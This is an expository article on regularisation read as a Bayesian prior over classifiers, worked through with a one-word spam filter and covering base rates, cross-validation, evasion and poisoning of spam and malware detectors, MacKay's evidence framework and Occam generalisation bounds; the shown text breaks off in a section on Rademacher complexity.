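# Regularisation as a prior over classifiers, and what it does for detectors under attack

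## Detectors, overfitting and the penalty term

Regularisation is a technique in statistics and machine learning for choosing among models that could all fit the same data. It adds a penalty to the quantity that the fitting procedure minimises, which puts some models at a disadvantage before any data come in. The mathematician Andrey Tikhonov applied the idea to integral equations, and ridge regression in statistics is a close relative of his method. In machine learning, the usual purpose of regularisation is to keep a model from matching accidents of its training examples.

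A detector is a classifier that either flags an input or lets it pass. Spam filters, malware scanners and intrusion alarms are detectors, and so are newer tools that look for machine-made images or for signs of deception inside a language model. Many detectors face attackers who want a bad input to get through. For these detectors, the penalty also affects what an attacker has to change, because it shapes how much weight each feature of an input carries.

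### Scores, thresholds and rare positives

A detector works on a list of numbers that describe the input, its features. For an email these might be counts of particular words. Write x for the list. The simplest detectors compute a linear score,

score(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b,

where each weight in w multiplies one feature and b is a constant. The detector flags x when the score passes a threshold. A positive weight on "lottery" pushes an email towards the spam side, and a negative weight on a colleague's name pushes it back. A neural network replaces the sum with a more complicated function, but the result is still a score, and someone still has to pick the threshold.

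Two rates describe how well a detector works. The detection rate (also called the true positive rate, or recall) is the share of bad inputs that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never lower it, and a detector that flags everything has both rates at 100%.

When bad inputs are rare, a detector with a 1% false positive rate can raise far more false alarms than genuine ones. If 100 of a million inputs are bad, a detector with a 99% detection rate catches 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless inputs, which is 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is genuine. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used the same proportions for a medical test before applying the argument to computer intrusions.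 He assumed a small installation with a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false positive rate of around 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine, and Axelsson expected that a security officer would by then have stopped paying attention. His traffic figures were assumptions, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector whose positives are rare.

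Researchers often use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative. Suppose two spam messages score 0.9 and 0.4, and three legitimate ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The spam message scores higher in five of the six spam-legitimate pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

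The AUROC can mislead because it ignores how rare positives are. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) drew the ROC curve for an artificial dataset with 100 negatives for each positive. The curve looked excellent, but at the point with 99% detection and 1% false positives, the detector raised 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. The researchers still think the AUROC is useful for comparing classifiers, but recommend computing the area only over false positive rates that users could tolerate.

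### Training loss plus a penalty

Fitting a detector means choosing w and b from labelled examples. A loss function assigns each example a number that grows as the score disagrees with the label, and the training error is the average loss over the examples used for fitting. The detector's performance in service depends on its average loss over new inputs from the same source. Nobody can compute that exactly, so practitioners estimate it on a test set of labelled examples held back from fitting. The generalisation gap is the difference between the error on new data and the training error.

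Suppose a spam filter is trained on 200 emails, and the word "Tuesday" happens to occur in four of them, all spam. A filter with a free weight for every word can lower its training error by treating "Tuesday" as evidence of spam, but on new mail that weight will mostly produce mistakes. Fitting an accident of the sample in this way is called overfitting, and it makes the filter's error on new data higher than it need be. An underfitted detector, by contrast, is too simple to capture the real pattern, so its training and test errors are both high, with little gap between them.

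A low training error is weaker evidence of a real pattern when the model is more flexible. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are data points can fit every point exactly, whatever the labels, as long as no two points share an input value. A perfect fit from such a model is therefore no evidence of a real pattern. *Generalization*, in Dive into Deep Learning, cautions that a model able to fit any labels may still do well on new data, as deep neural networks often do. A large gap between training error and error on new data is also acceptable if the error on new data is low. The
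 chapter describes a model's complexity in terms of the number of its parameters and the range of values they may take, and a penalty acts on that range.

The regularised objective is

minimise over w and b: (1/n) Σ loss(w·xᵢ + b, yᵢ) + λ · penalty(w),

where the sum runs over the n training examples, yᵢ is the label of example i, and λ is the penalty strength. With λ at zero only the training loss counts. As λ grows the weights shrink towards zero, and eventually the detector underfits.

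The penalty is normally some measure of the size of w, and the three common measures are the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. For the weight vector w = (3, −4, 0) they come to:

- ℓ1, the sum of absolute weights: 3 + 4 + 0 = 7
- ℓ2, the root of the sum of squares: √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5
- ℓ∞, the largest absolute weight: 4

The norms disagree about which vectors are large. The vectors (6, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2) have the same ℓ1 norm, 6. Their ℓ2 norms are 6 and about 3.5, and their ℓ∞ norms are 6 and 2. So a penalty on the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm makes it cheaper to spread a given total of weight over several features than to pile it on one, while an ℓ1 penalty charges the same for both. (Each norm also has a partner, its dual norm, that links the size of the weights to the damage a perturbed input can do.)

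With the squared ℓ2 norm as the penalty, the choice between two candidate detectors can depend on λ. Detector A has weights (3, −4, 0) and a training loss of 0.10. Detector B has weights (2, 0, 0) and a training loss of 0.30. Their penalties are 25 and 4. At λ = 0.001 the totals are 0.125 for A and 0.304 for B, so the procedure picks A. At λ = 0.02 they are 0.60 and 0.38, so it picks B, although B fits the training data worse. The data are the same in both cases, but the larger λ penalises large weights more heavily. This weighted penalty can also be read as a prior, a belief held in advance about which weights are likely.

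### Choosing the penalty strength

The training loss is unsuitable for choosing λ because it is always lowest at λ = 0. The test set is also unsuitable. Once someone has picked λ for its low test error, that error is no longer an unbiased estimate of the error on new data, and no unused data remains to reveal the bias.

Practitioners usually choose λ by K-fold cross-validation. They split the training examples at random into K equal parts, or folds, with K often 5 or 10. For each candidate λ, they fit the detector K times, each time leaving out a different fold and measuring the error on it. They keep the λ with the lowest average error and refit the detector on all the training data. The detection threshold should also be chosen without the test data, since Arp and colleagues count tuning it on test data among the common ways security papers overstate their results.

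The winning average is, strictly speaking, different from the error of the detector that will go into service. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary least-squares regression, cross-validation estimates the average error over many training sets from the same population better than it estimates the error of the one model in hand. The usual error bars can also be much too narrow. In one of their simulations, with 90 examples, 1,000 features and an ℓ1 penalty, intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. This happens because every example is used for both training and testing, so the errors in different folds are correlated.

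This seems to matter less for choosing λ than for reporting an error rate. Bates and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that comparing two models is in some sense an easier statistical task than estimating how well either will perform. But a designer with few examples and many features should not place much trust in the second decimal place of an estimated error rate.

### Small samples, shifted data and attackers

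A detector can do worse on new data than on its training data for three different reasons, and cross-validation measures only one of them, the effect of a small sample. The weight on "Tuesday" is an example of this effect, because it comes from a chance correlation in the training data. The correlation is unlikely to recur in the held-out fold, so the weight raises the error there, and cross-validation tends to select a λ large enough to shrink it. More data would also fix the problem.

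The calculation assumes that the training examples and the new inputs are independent draws from one distribution. Dive into Deep Learning states that without this assumption, or another in its place, we can conclude nothing about error on new data. Any difference between the data a detector trained on and the data it later receives is a distribution shift. One kind is label shift, which the University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* defines as a change in how common each class is. If spam falls from half of all mail to a hundredth, a much larger share of the messages a filter flags can be false alarms, even if its detection rate and false positive rate stay the same. Another kind is concept shift, in which the relationship between features and label changes. For example, people may come to regard a newsletter they once welcomed as spam.

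Arp and colleagues combined 10,000 harmless Android apps from Google's store with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app markets, and trained a linear support vector machine (a standard way of fitting a linear score) on the features of the Drebin malware detector. Recall was 0.964. When they replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 from Google's store, recall fell to 0.846. Accuracy fell only from 0.994 to 0.980, but with ten harmless apps for each malicious one, a detector that never flags anything scores 0.909. One of the first classifier's five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of the Google store, so it had learnt in part to tell where an app came from. Every fold of the first dataset contained this shortcut, so cross-validation would have hidden the problem and favoured classifiers that relied on the shortcut.

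Such problems are common in the literature. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found sampling bias, at least in part, in 90% of them. More than half had an inappropriate threat model, meaning the researchers had not properly considered attacks on the learning system itself. The papers date from the 2010s, but a 2026 review, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, still advises researchers to read Arp and colleagues' catalogue of ten common pitfalls before designing an experiment.

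An adaptive attacker also causes a distribution shift, but aims it at a particular detector. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes the history of spam in these terms. Spammers misspelt incriminating words and added innocent ones to get past text filters, and around 2005 they moved the message into an attached image. Filter designers responded with software that reads text in images, and the spammers then obscured the images with random noise. Cross-validation cannot anticipate these changes, because the inputs in every fold predate the detector. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend simulating attacks of increasing strength before deployment and plotting how performance declines. They sketch crossing curves for two hypothetical classifiers, in which the one that is more accurate on ordinary data does worse under attack, so a designer who chose λ by cross-validation alone would pick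 the wrong classifier.

### What the attacker knows and controls

Claims about robustness mean little without a description of the attacker. The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and the form of the model. Against a linear detector, such an attacker can read off w and change whichever features lower the score most for the least effort. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs, but that may be enough to evade the detector. If the system returns scores, the attacker can use them to estimate which changes help. If it returns only decisions, the attacker can search along the boundary between flagged and unflagged inputs. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

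Between these extremes, an attacker who knows the features and can collect similar data may train a substitute detector, craft an attack against it, and try that attack on the real one. Biggio and Roli also doubt that any attacker in practice knows nothing about the detector. Someone attacking a malware detector, for example, must at least know what kind of behaviour it examines, because adding code that never runs has no effect on a detector that watches programs as they run.

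Attacks also differ in timing. In evasion, the attacker changes an input at deployment so that a trained detector fails to flag it. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with training, for instance by slipping mislabelled emails into a spam filter's training data. Both have practical limits, because a malicious program must still do its damage after the changes and a spam message must still make sense to its reader.

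Arp and colleagues advise testing against white-box attackers where possible, following the principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. They also suggest that a model that relies on a few features may be easier to evade than a properly regularised one designed with security in mind, though they add that the details of the application matter.

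## A small spam filter: how a penalty becomes a prior

The penalised objective also follows from Bayes' rule, which updates probabilities when data arrive. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear spam filter, makes this easy to show because its loss is already the negative logarithm of a probability. If the filter's only feature is a single word, the results are easy to check by hand.

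### From Bayes' rule to a penalised loss

Logistic regression converts the linear score into a probability that the message is spam:

P(spam | x, w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

A score of 0 means a 50% probability of spam, a score of 2 about 88%, and a score of −2 about 12%. If y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, one formula gives the probability of either label: P(y | x, w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−y·score)).

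Before seeing any mail, the designer assigns a probability density P(w), called the prior, to every possible list of weights w. The derivation then takes four steps.

1. The likelihood is the probability of the observed labels, given the messages and the weights. If each label is independent of the others, the likelihood is the product of P(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) over the training set.
2. Bayes' rule combines likelihood and prior into the posterior: P(w | data) = P(data | w) · P(w) / P(data).
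3. P(data) is the same for every w, so it has no effect on which w has the highest posterior density. That w is the maximum a posteriori estimate, or MAP estimate.
4. The negative logarithm turns the product into a sum and the maximum into a minimum. The MAP estimate therefore minimises Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ·scoreᵢ)) − log P(w).

The first term is the logistic loss, summed over the training examples, and the second is a penalty. David MacKay went through the same steps for curve fitting in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), where he described this reading of regularisation as already well known. Conversely, for any penalty where e^(−λ·penalty) has a finite integral, dividing e^(−λ·penalty) by that integral gives a prior.

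For a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance τ², the log density of one weight is −w²/(2τ²) plus a constant. Summing the log densities over all the weights and reversing the sign gives ‖w‖₂²/(2τ²) plus a constant, so the penalty is the squared ℓ2 norm with λ = 1/(2τ²). A Laplace prior with scale s has density e^(−|w|/s)/(2s), and the same calculation gives the ℓ1 norm.

| Penalty | Prior on the weights | λ, with summed loss |
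|---|---|---|
| squared ℓ2 norm | independent Gaussians, mean 0, variance τ² | 1/(2τ²) |
| ℓ1 norm | independent Laplace distributions, mean 0, scale s | 1/s |
| ℓ∞ norm | one joint density proportional to exp(−λ‖w‖∞) | λ itself |

Unlike the other two priors, the ℓ∞ prior makes the weights dependent on each other. One can draw d weights from it by first drawing a ceiling r from a density proportional to r^(d−1)·e^(−λr), then setting one weight, chosen at random, to +r or −r, and drawing the rest uniformly between −r and r. Someone who holds this prior expects many weights of comparable size and no single weight far above the others.

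These values of λ apply to a summed loss. The objective in the previous section averaged the loss over the N training examples, which changes the Gaussian's λ to 1/(2Nτ²). A designer who uses the average loss and always sets λ to 0.01 therefore uses a prior variance of 0.25 with 200 emails and 0.0025 with 20,000. The designer has to reduce λ as N grows to keep the same prior.

### One word, seen n times

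Suppose a word occurs in n spam messages and in no legitimate ones. The filter's only feature is 1 if a message contains the word and 0 otherwise. Its weight is w, and the bias is 0. Messages without the word score 0 whatever the weight, so they add only a constant to the loss. The n spam messages with the word each score w, and their total loss is n·log(1 + e^(−w)).

The slope of this loss is −n/(1 + e^w), which is negative for every w. Without a penalty, a larger weight always fits better, so the weight grows without limit. After a single spam message, the filter would give every later message containing the word a spam probability of almost 1.

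The Gaussian prior with variance 1 adds a penalty of w²/2, whose slope is w, so the minimum is where w = n/(1 + e^w). This can be solved in a few rounds of trial and error. The Laplace prior with scale 1 adds |w|, whose slope is 1 for any positive weight, so the minimum is where n/(1 + e^w) = 1, which gives w = log(n − 1). This formula holds only for n ≥ 2. At w = 0 the loss falls at a rate of n/2 as w increases, so with one message the penalty rises faster than the loss falls, and the weight stays at exactly 0. With two messages the rates are equal and the weight is still 0.

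| Spam messages with the word | No penalty | Gaussian prior, variance 1 | Laplace prior, scale 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 0.40 (60%) | 0 (50%) |
| 3 | no limit | 0.88 (71%) | 0.69 (67%) |
| 30 | no limit | 2.43 (92%) | 3.37 (97%) |

The percentages are the filter's probabilities that a message containing the word is spam.

Under the Gaussian prior, most words carry some evidence but very few carry a lot. Seeing a word in one message therefore moves its weight a little, and even after 30 messages the weight is well below the estimate under a Laplace prior. The Laplace prior makes weights close to 0 and weights far from 0 both relatively common. Its MAP estimate stays at 0 for a word seen once, but grows faster as more messages contain the word. The two estimates cross between three and four messages, at a weight of 1, where both penalties have the same slope.

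The Gaussian estimate depends only on the product n·τ². A word seen 30 times under a prior of variance 0.1 gets the same weight, 0.88, as a word seen three times under a prior of variance 1. So in this example, tightening the prior has the same effect as reducing the counts. The Laplace estimate likewise depends only on the product n·s.

Under either prior, a word that appears in spam by coincidence gets the same weight as a real sign of spam with the same counts. "Tuesday" in the earlier example occurred in four emails, all spam, and would get a weight of 1.04 under the Gaussian prior and 1.10 under the Laplace. "Lottery" would get the same weights from the same counts. A Gaussian prior with variance 0.1 reduces both words' weights to 0.18. That is an improvement only if most words with such counts are coincidences, and the prior encodes an assumption about how often they are.

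With one feature, the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ penalties are identical. They separate when two words always occur together. Suppose both words appear in the same three spam messages and λ is 1. The ℓ1 penalty gives the pair a total weight of 0.69 and leaves the split between them open. The ℓ∞ penalty counts only the larger weight, so an equal split is cheapest, and each word gets 0.80. The squared ℓ2 penalty with variance 1 also splits evenly, at 0.65 each. (How weight is spread over features matters a great deal once an attacker starts changing the inputs.)

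### Counting in bits

The prior can also be read as a code. An efficient code spends about −log₂ P bits on a message of probability P, so an event with probability 1/8 takes three bits. Imagine that a sender wants to transmit the spam labels to someone who already has the emails. With no filter, each label takes one bit. The sender can also transmit a weight first, and then use the filter's probabilities to encode the labels more briefly. The total length is

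−log₂ P(w) − log₂ P(labels | w),

which is the MAP objective in different units. (A sender has to round the weight to some precision, but at a fixed precision this adds the same number of bits for every weight, so the comparisons below leave it out.)

Under the Laplace prior, with three spam messages, sending a weight of 0.69 instead of 0 takes one extra bit but reduces the labels from 3 bits to about 1.75, a net saving of a quarter of a bit. With 30 messages, a weight of 3.37 takes 4.9 extra bits and reduces the labels from 30 bits to 1.5. With one message, a weight of 0.40 would save 0.26 bits on the label. That weight is worth sending under the Gaussian prior, where it takes 0.12 extra bits, but not under the Laplace prior, where it takes 0.58.

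The same count of bits applies to what MacKay, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, calls the "Sure Thing" hypothesis, which predicts exactly the data that occurred. For 200 emails, this hypothesis would list all 200 labels and have a likelihood of 1. But there are 2²⁰⁰ such lists, and if they all have the same prior probability, specifying one takes 200 bits, as many as sending the labels directly. Some bounds on the generalisation gap use the same quantity, −log P, to measure complexity.

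Description length is one way to make Occam's razor precise, since simpler classifiers get shorter codes and therefore higher prior probabilities. MacKay gives the example of Patrick and Wallace, who studied the geometry of ancient stone circles and set each theory's prior by the length of a computer program that decodes the data under that theory. He distinguishes this from a second razor that works without a prior bias against complexity. The second razor depends on P(data), the denominator that the MAP derivation discards. MacKay calls P(data) the evidence for a model, and it is the likelihood averaged over the model's prior.

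Suppose the one-word filter's word occurs in three messages, which can have eight patterns of labels. A model that fixes the word's weight at 0 gives each pattern probability 0.125. A more flexible model, which gives the weight a Gaussian prior with variance 1, gives probability 0.19 to "all spam", 0.19 to "all legitimate", and 0.103 to each of the six mixed patterns. It gives more probability than the first model to the two patterns that a telling word would produce, and less to the other six, because its probabilities must also add up to 1. If the labels turn out mixed, the evidence favours the simpler model, even though the flexible one can fit them at least as well, since its weight can also be 0.

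For larger models, MacKay approximates the evidence as the best-fit likelihood multiplied by an "Occam factor". With one parameter, this factor is the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. It is small when the prior allows a wide range of values but fitting the data requires a finely tuned one. The negative base-2 logarithm of the evidence is the length, in bits, of the ideal shortest message that encodes the data using the model. MacKay saw no advantage in working with message lengths, because calculating them also requires approximation, and recommended approximating the evidence directly.

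Bayesians disagree about whether smaller models are better. The statistician Andrew Gelman, replying to MacKay in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), wrote that he almost always wishes he were fitting a bigger model than the one he has. He usually doesn't fit one because his models are crude, and bigger models need bigger priors. The two positions are closer than they sound, at least for a spam filter, because a filter with a weight for every word in the language need not overfit if its prior keeps most of those weights small.

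### The peak and the rest of the posterior

The MAP estimate is a single point and can summarise the posterior poorly. For a word seen once, the MAP weight under the Laplace prior is exactly 0, so a filter using it ignores the word. Under the full posterior, however, the weight has a 69% probability of being positive and a mean of π²/6 − 1, or about 0.64. Averaging over this posterior gives a 61% probability that the next message containing the word is spam, compared with 50% from the MAP weight. Under the Gaussian prior, the MAP weight (0.40) and the posterior mean (0.41) are nearly equal.

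So a designer who chooses an ℓ1 penalty to get zeros should not claim to believe that most weights are zero. A draw from a Laplace distribution is exactly 0 with probability 0, although it is often close. With scale 1, about 950 of 10,000 drawn weights would lie within 0.1 of zero, compared with about 800 for a Gaussian of variance 1. The fitted filter contains zeros because |w| has a corner at 0 and the designer keeps only the peak of the posterior. Someone who believes that most words are irrelevant needs a prior that puts a lump of probability on 0 itself, and such priors are much harder to compute with.

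In many dimensions, the peak of a probability density can lie far from nearly all of the probability. MacKay's *Hyperparameters* gives the example of 1,000 independent Gaussian weights with variance 1. The density is highest where every weight is 0, but 90% of the probability lies in a shell about 31.6 units from that point and 2.8 units thick.

He also gives an example in which using the posterior's peak as the estimate produces badly wrong answers. Noisy measurements of some property of four objects are 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8, with a noise level of 1. The prior is Gaussian with an unknown variance. One method averages over this variance and then takes the MAP estimate, which gives reasonable values of 2.8, −2.8, 2.4 and −2.4. Adding four unmeasured objects provides no information, but the MAP estimates for the first four collapse to between −0.04 and 0.04, with error bars of only 0.11.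 This happens because the posterior has a tall, narrow peak near zero that contains little of the probability.

A spam filter with a fixed λ avoids this failure, because words that never occur in the training mail get a weight of 0 and don't affect the other weights. The failure arises when a designer treats λ as unknown, averages over it, and then uses the peak of the resulting posterior as the estimate of the weights. MacKay's general advice is to focus on predictions and to use point estimates only as a step towards them.

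### Coordinates and units

The peak of a density also moves when the same quantity is expressed in a different variable. We can describe the one-word filter by its weight w or by its spam probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), and the Laplace prior on w determines a prior on p. After three spam messages, the MAP estimate of w is 0.69, which makes p equal to 2/3. But with the same prior and data, the posterior density of p is proportional to p above one half, so it peaks at p = 1, where the weight is infinite. The gap is smaller with the Gaussian prior, which gives p = 0.71 when we maximise the density of w and 0.77 when we maximise the density of p.

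This is because a density is probability per unit length, and changing from w to p stretches some parts of the line more than others. Posterior means of a given quantity and posterior probabilities of events don't depend on the choice of coordinates. For MAP estimates, the prior that corresponds to a penalty depends on the coordinates as well as on the penalty's formula. Logistic regression customarily uses the weights as coordinates, but Bayes' rule doesn't require that choice.

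Rescaling a feature has a more practical effect because it changes the prior. Suppose a programmer records the word's presence as 10 instead of 1. A weight one tenth as large now gives the same score, so if the penalty stays the same, a Gaussian prior of variance 1 on the new weight is equivalent to one of variance 100 on the old weight. For a word seen in one spam message, this raises the score from 0.40 to 3.36 and the spam probability from 60% to 97%. With the Laplace prior, the probability rises from 50% to 90%.

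The usual remedy is to standardise every feature, dividing it by its standard deviation. This removes the effect of units but also changes the prior. A word that occurs in one message in a thousand has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so standardising multiplies its value by about 32 and the prior variance of its weight, on the original scale, by about 1,000. Rare words therefore get a very loose prior, which is the opposite of what a designer worried about coincidences like "Tuesday" would want. It seems best to treat feature scaling as part of the prior and to choose both together.

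### A prior chosen after the data

In practice, designers choose λ by cross-validation, after seeing the data. A strict Bayesian would say that a λ chosen this way does not express a prior belief. MacKay raised this objection to his own method in a section titled "But That Sounds Like Determining Your Prior after the Data Have Arrived!"

His method chooses the λ with the highest evidence. With a very small λ, the prior covers an enormous range of weights, most of which predict the data badly, so the average likelihood is low. A very large λ rules out the weights that would fit. For a Gaussian prior, the best variance satisfies

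τ² = (sum of the squared fitted weights) / γ,

where γ is the number of weights that the data determine well. Each direction in the space of weights adds a number between 0 and 1 to γ, close to 1 if the data constrain that direction much more tightly than the prior does. The formula resembles the ordinary estimate of a variance from γ samples. Both sides depend on τ², so a program has to repeat the calculation until it settles.

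MacKay replies that the real prior is the whole family of priors, one for each λ, each weighted by how plausible that λ was before the data arrived. The correct procedure is then to average over the family. If the evidence has a sharp peak at one value of λ, using that value alone gives nearly the same predictions as the average. In the example with the four unmeasured objects, this approximation leaves the estimates for the measured objects unchanged at 2.8, −2.8, 2.5 and −2.5.

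MacKay's first paper compared the method with held-out data on a single curve-fitting problem with 60 adjustable coefficients. The evidence was highest at a regularisation constant of 2.5, with an error range from 1.3 to 5.0. The error on two test sets, each more than twice as large as the data used for fitting, had less clearly defined and more widely scattered minima. *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) also found that, for neural networks well matched to the problem, the evidence correlated well with performance on new data. A designer who doubts that the model suits the problem therefore has more reason to keep a validation set.

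The reply also depends on having enough well-determined weights. If γ is the number of such weights, the uncertainty in log λ is roughly √(2/γ), so 200 of them determine λ to within about 10%, whereas two hardly constrain it. With our single word, the method fails. If the word occurs in one spam message, the evidence is exactly one half whatever the prior variance. If it occurs in three, the evidence is 0.125 for a variance of 0, 0.19 for a variance of 1, and approaches 0.5 as the variance grows without limit, so maximising the evidence would remove the penalty. To learn from data how large weights tend to be, the designer needs many words that share a prior.

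### The same penalty from a different prior

Even with λ fixed in advance, we can't infer a user's prior from the penalty alone. Gribonval (2011), in *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, proved that when a signal is estimated from measurements with Gaussian noise, the posterior mean under any prior is also the solution of a least-squares problem with some penalty. Reading that solution as a MAP estimate would imply a prior proportional to e^(−penalty), which generally differs from the prior used to compute the posterior mean.

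Suppose an unknown weight is either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and a measurement d equals the weight plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The posterior mean is tanh(d), which lies between −1 and 1. This is also the value of w that minimises (d − w)²/2 plus a penalty that is lowest at w = 0 and rises towards ±1. Reading this penalty as a negative log prior would imply that 0 is the most probable weight, even though the weight is never 0 under the actual prior.

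The converse holds only for certain penalties. The ℓ1 penalty is not one of them, because under Gaussian noise a posterior mean changes smoothly with the data, while an ℓ1 estimate stays at 0 over a range of data and its slope jumps where it leaves 0. *Reconciling “priors” & “priors” without prejudice?* (Gribonval and Machart, 2013) extended the result to signals observed through a linear transformation and to correlated noise. Neither paper's theorem covers logistic regression, where the outputs are labels. But there too, the MAP reading is one way to justify a penalty, and a designer can use the penalty without holding the corresponding beliefs.

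### When the loss is not a likelihood

The derivation also requires the loss to be the negative logarithm of a probability. This is true of the logistic loss but not of the hinge loss, which is used in support vector machines, a common choice for spam and malware detectors. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y·score), so it is 0 for any example on the correct side with a score of at least 1 in magnitude. A support vector machine minimises ½‖w‖₂² plus C times the summed hinge loss, so a small C means a strong penalty.

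The first term corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance 1, as Sollich (2002) explains in *Bayesian Methods for Support Vector Machines*. To interpret the second term as a probability too, we would have to treat e^(−C·loss), times some constant, as the probability of each label. The probabilities of the two labels should then add up to 1 at every score. But with C = 1 and the largest constant that keeps the sum from exceeding 1, they add up to 0.65 at a score of 0, 1 at scores of ±1, and 0.90 at a score of 3.

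Dividing by the sum would fix the probabilities but change the objective, and its minimum would no longer be the support vector machine. Sollich keeps the minimum where it is by describing an imaginary process that draws a classifier from the Gaussian prior and then draws inputs and labels one by one. At each draw, with the missing probability, the process discards everything, including the classifier, and starts again. Classifiers that give many inputs scores between −1 and 1 are less likely to survive until the data set is complete. The effective prior is therefore the Gaussian multiplied by a survival factor that depends on the number of training examples. A prior that changes with the sample size is odd, though Sollich points out that the relevance vector machine, another method of the time, has a prior that depends even on where the training inputs lie. In his simulations, the extra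 factor made no qualitative difference to the classifiers drawn from the prior.

Making the probabilities sum to one matters when choosing C by the evidence. *The Evidence Framework Applied to Support Vector Machines* (Kwok, 2000) had already used MacKay's framework to adjust the penalty strength automatically. Sollich showed that with a properly normalised model, the average log evidence is highest at the true settings, if they exist. Without normalisation, this is not guaranteed.

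Cross-validation can't settle the matter either. Doubling C and halving the prior variance gives exactly the same fitted classifier, and therefore the same error on every fold, but it changes the probabilities assigned to the labels. A support vector machine tuned by cross-validation can thus be a good detector even though the tuning doesn't determine how confident anyone should be in a particular flag.

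## Networks that memorise random labels: what limits overfitting

A prior can also guarantee a limit on how far a classifier's error on new data exceeds its training error, whether or not anyone believes the prior. The limit is tighter for classifiers with a higher prior probability. This explains fairly well why penalties work for small filters. Large neural networks are harder to explain, because they can memorise random labels but still do well on new data when trained on real labels.

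### The Occam bound

Start with a single classifier h that someone chose before looking at the training data. Write R̂(h) for its error rate on the n training examples and R(h) for its error rate on new inputs from the same source. On each training example h errs with probability R(h), independently of the others, so R̂(h) behaves like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, such a share rarely falls far below its expected value:

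P(R(h) ≥ R̂(h) + t) ≤ e^(−2nt²).

With 10,000 examples and t = 0.03, the right-hand side is e^(−18), about 1 in 66 million.

The inequality does not cover a trained classifier, because training selects it for doing well on these particular examples. Similarly, someone who tosses enough fair coins several times each will find one that shows mostly heads by luck. The usual solution is to make the inequality hold for every candidate classifier at once. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a short proof.

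1. Before seeing the data, fix a prior P(h) over a countable set of classifiers, and a small probability δ of failure.
2. Give each classifier its own allowance t(h), chosen so that e^(−2n·t(h)²) = P(h)·δ. Classifiers with a low prior probability get a larger allowance.
3. The probability that at least one classifier exceeds its allowance is at most the sum of the separate probabilities (the union bound). The priors add up to 1, so this sum is at most δ.
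4. Solve for t(h). With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the set, including the one that training selects, satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n).

The quantity ln 1/P(h) is the description length from the spam filter, multiplied by ln 2 to convert bits to natural logarithms. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.03 for a rule that takes 20 bits to describe and 0.26 for a 2,000-bit rule. For a classifier that stores the 10,000 training labels at one bit each, the term is 0.59, which is a worse guarantee than the 0.5 error rate of a coin toss. More data does not help such a classifier, because its description grows as fast as the sample and the added term never falls below √(ln 2 / 2), or 0.59.

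The bound also applies to neural networks, because computers store each weight with finite precision, which makes the set of possible networks finite. The prior must be independent of the training data, but it doesn't have to match the penalty used in training. A poor prior makes the bound loose but still valid. If the prior is uniform over a finite set, the added term is the same for every classifier and the bound reduces to the standard textbook one, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out.

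Choosing the classifier with the lowest guaranteed error is a form of structural risk minimisation, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis set out in 1974. In its usual version, the designer arranges classifiers in a sequence of increasingly rich classes and adds to the training error a term that grows with the richness of the class. Suppose a 20-bit rule has a training error of 10% and a 2,000-bit rule has one of 2%. With 10,000 examples, their guaranteed errors are 12.9% and 28.4%, so the designer would choose the short rule. With a million examples, the guaranteed errors fall to 10.3% and 4.6%, and the designer would choose the long one.

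When the MAP objective is averaged over the n examples, the prior's contribution shrinks as 1/n. Its contribution to the bound shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n, so minimising the bound penalises complexity for longer as data accumulate. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, note that designers do not use such bounds directly because they cover the worst case and so are loose. In practice, the bounds have served to justify adding a penalty at all.

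### Weight norms and distributions over classifiers

A linear detector also has a bound that depends on the size of its weights. The bound starts from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of classifiers can match random labels. Each training input gets a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by coin toss, and the complexity is the highest correlation between those labels and the scores of any classifier in the class, averaged over many sets of tosses.

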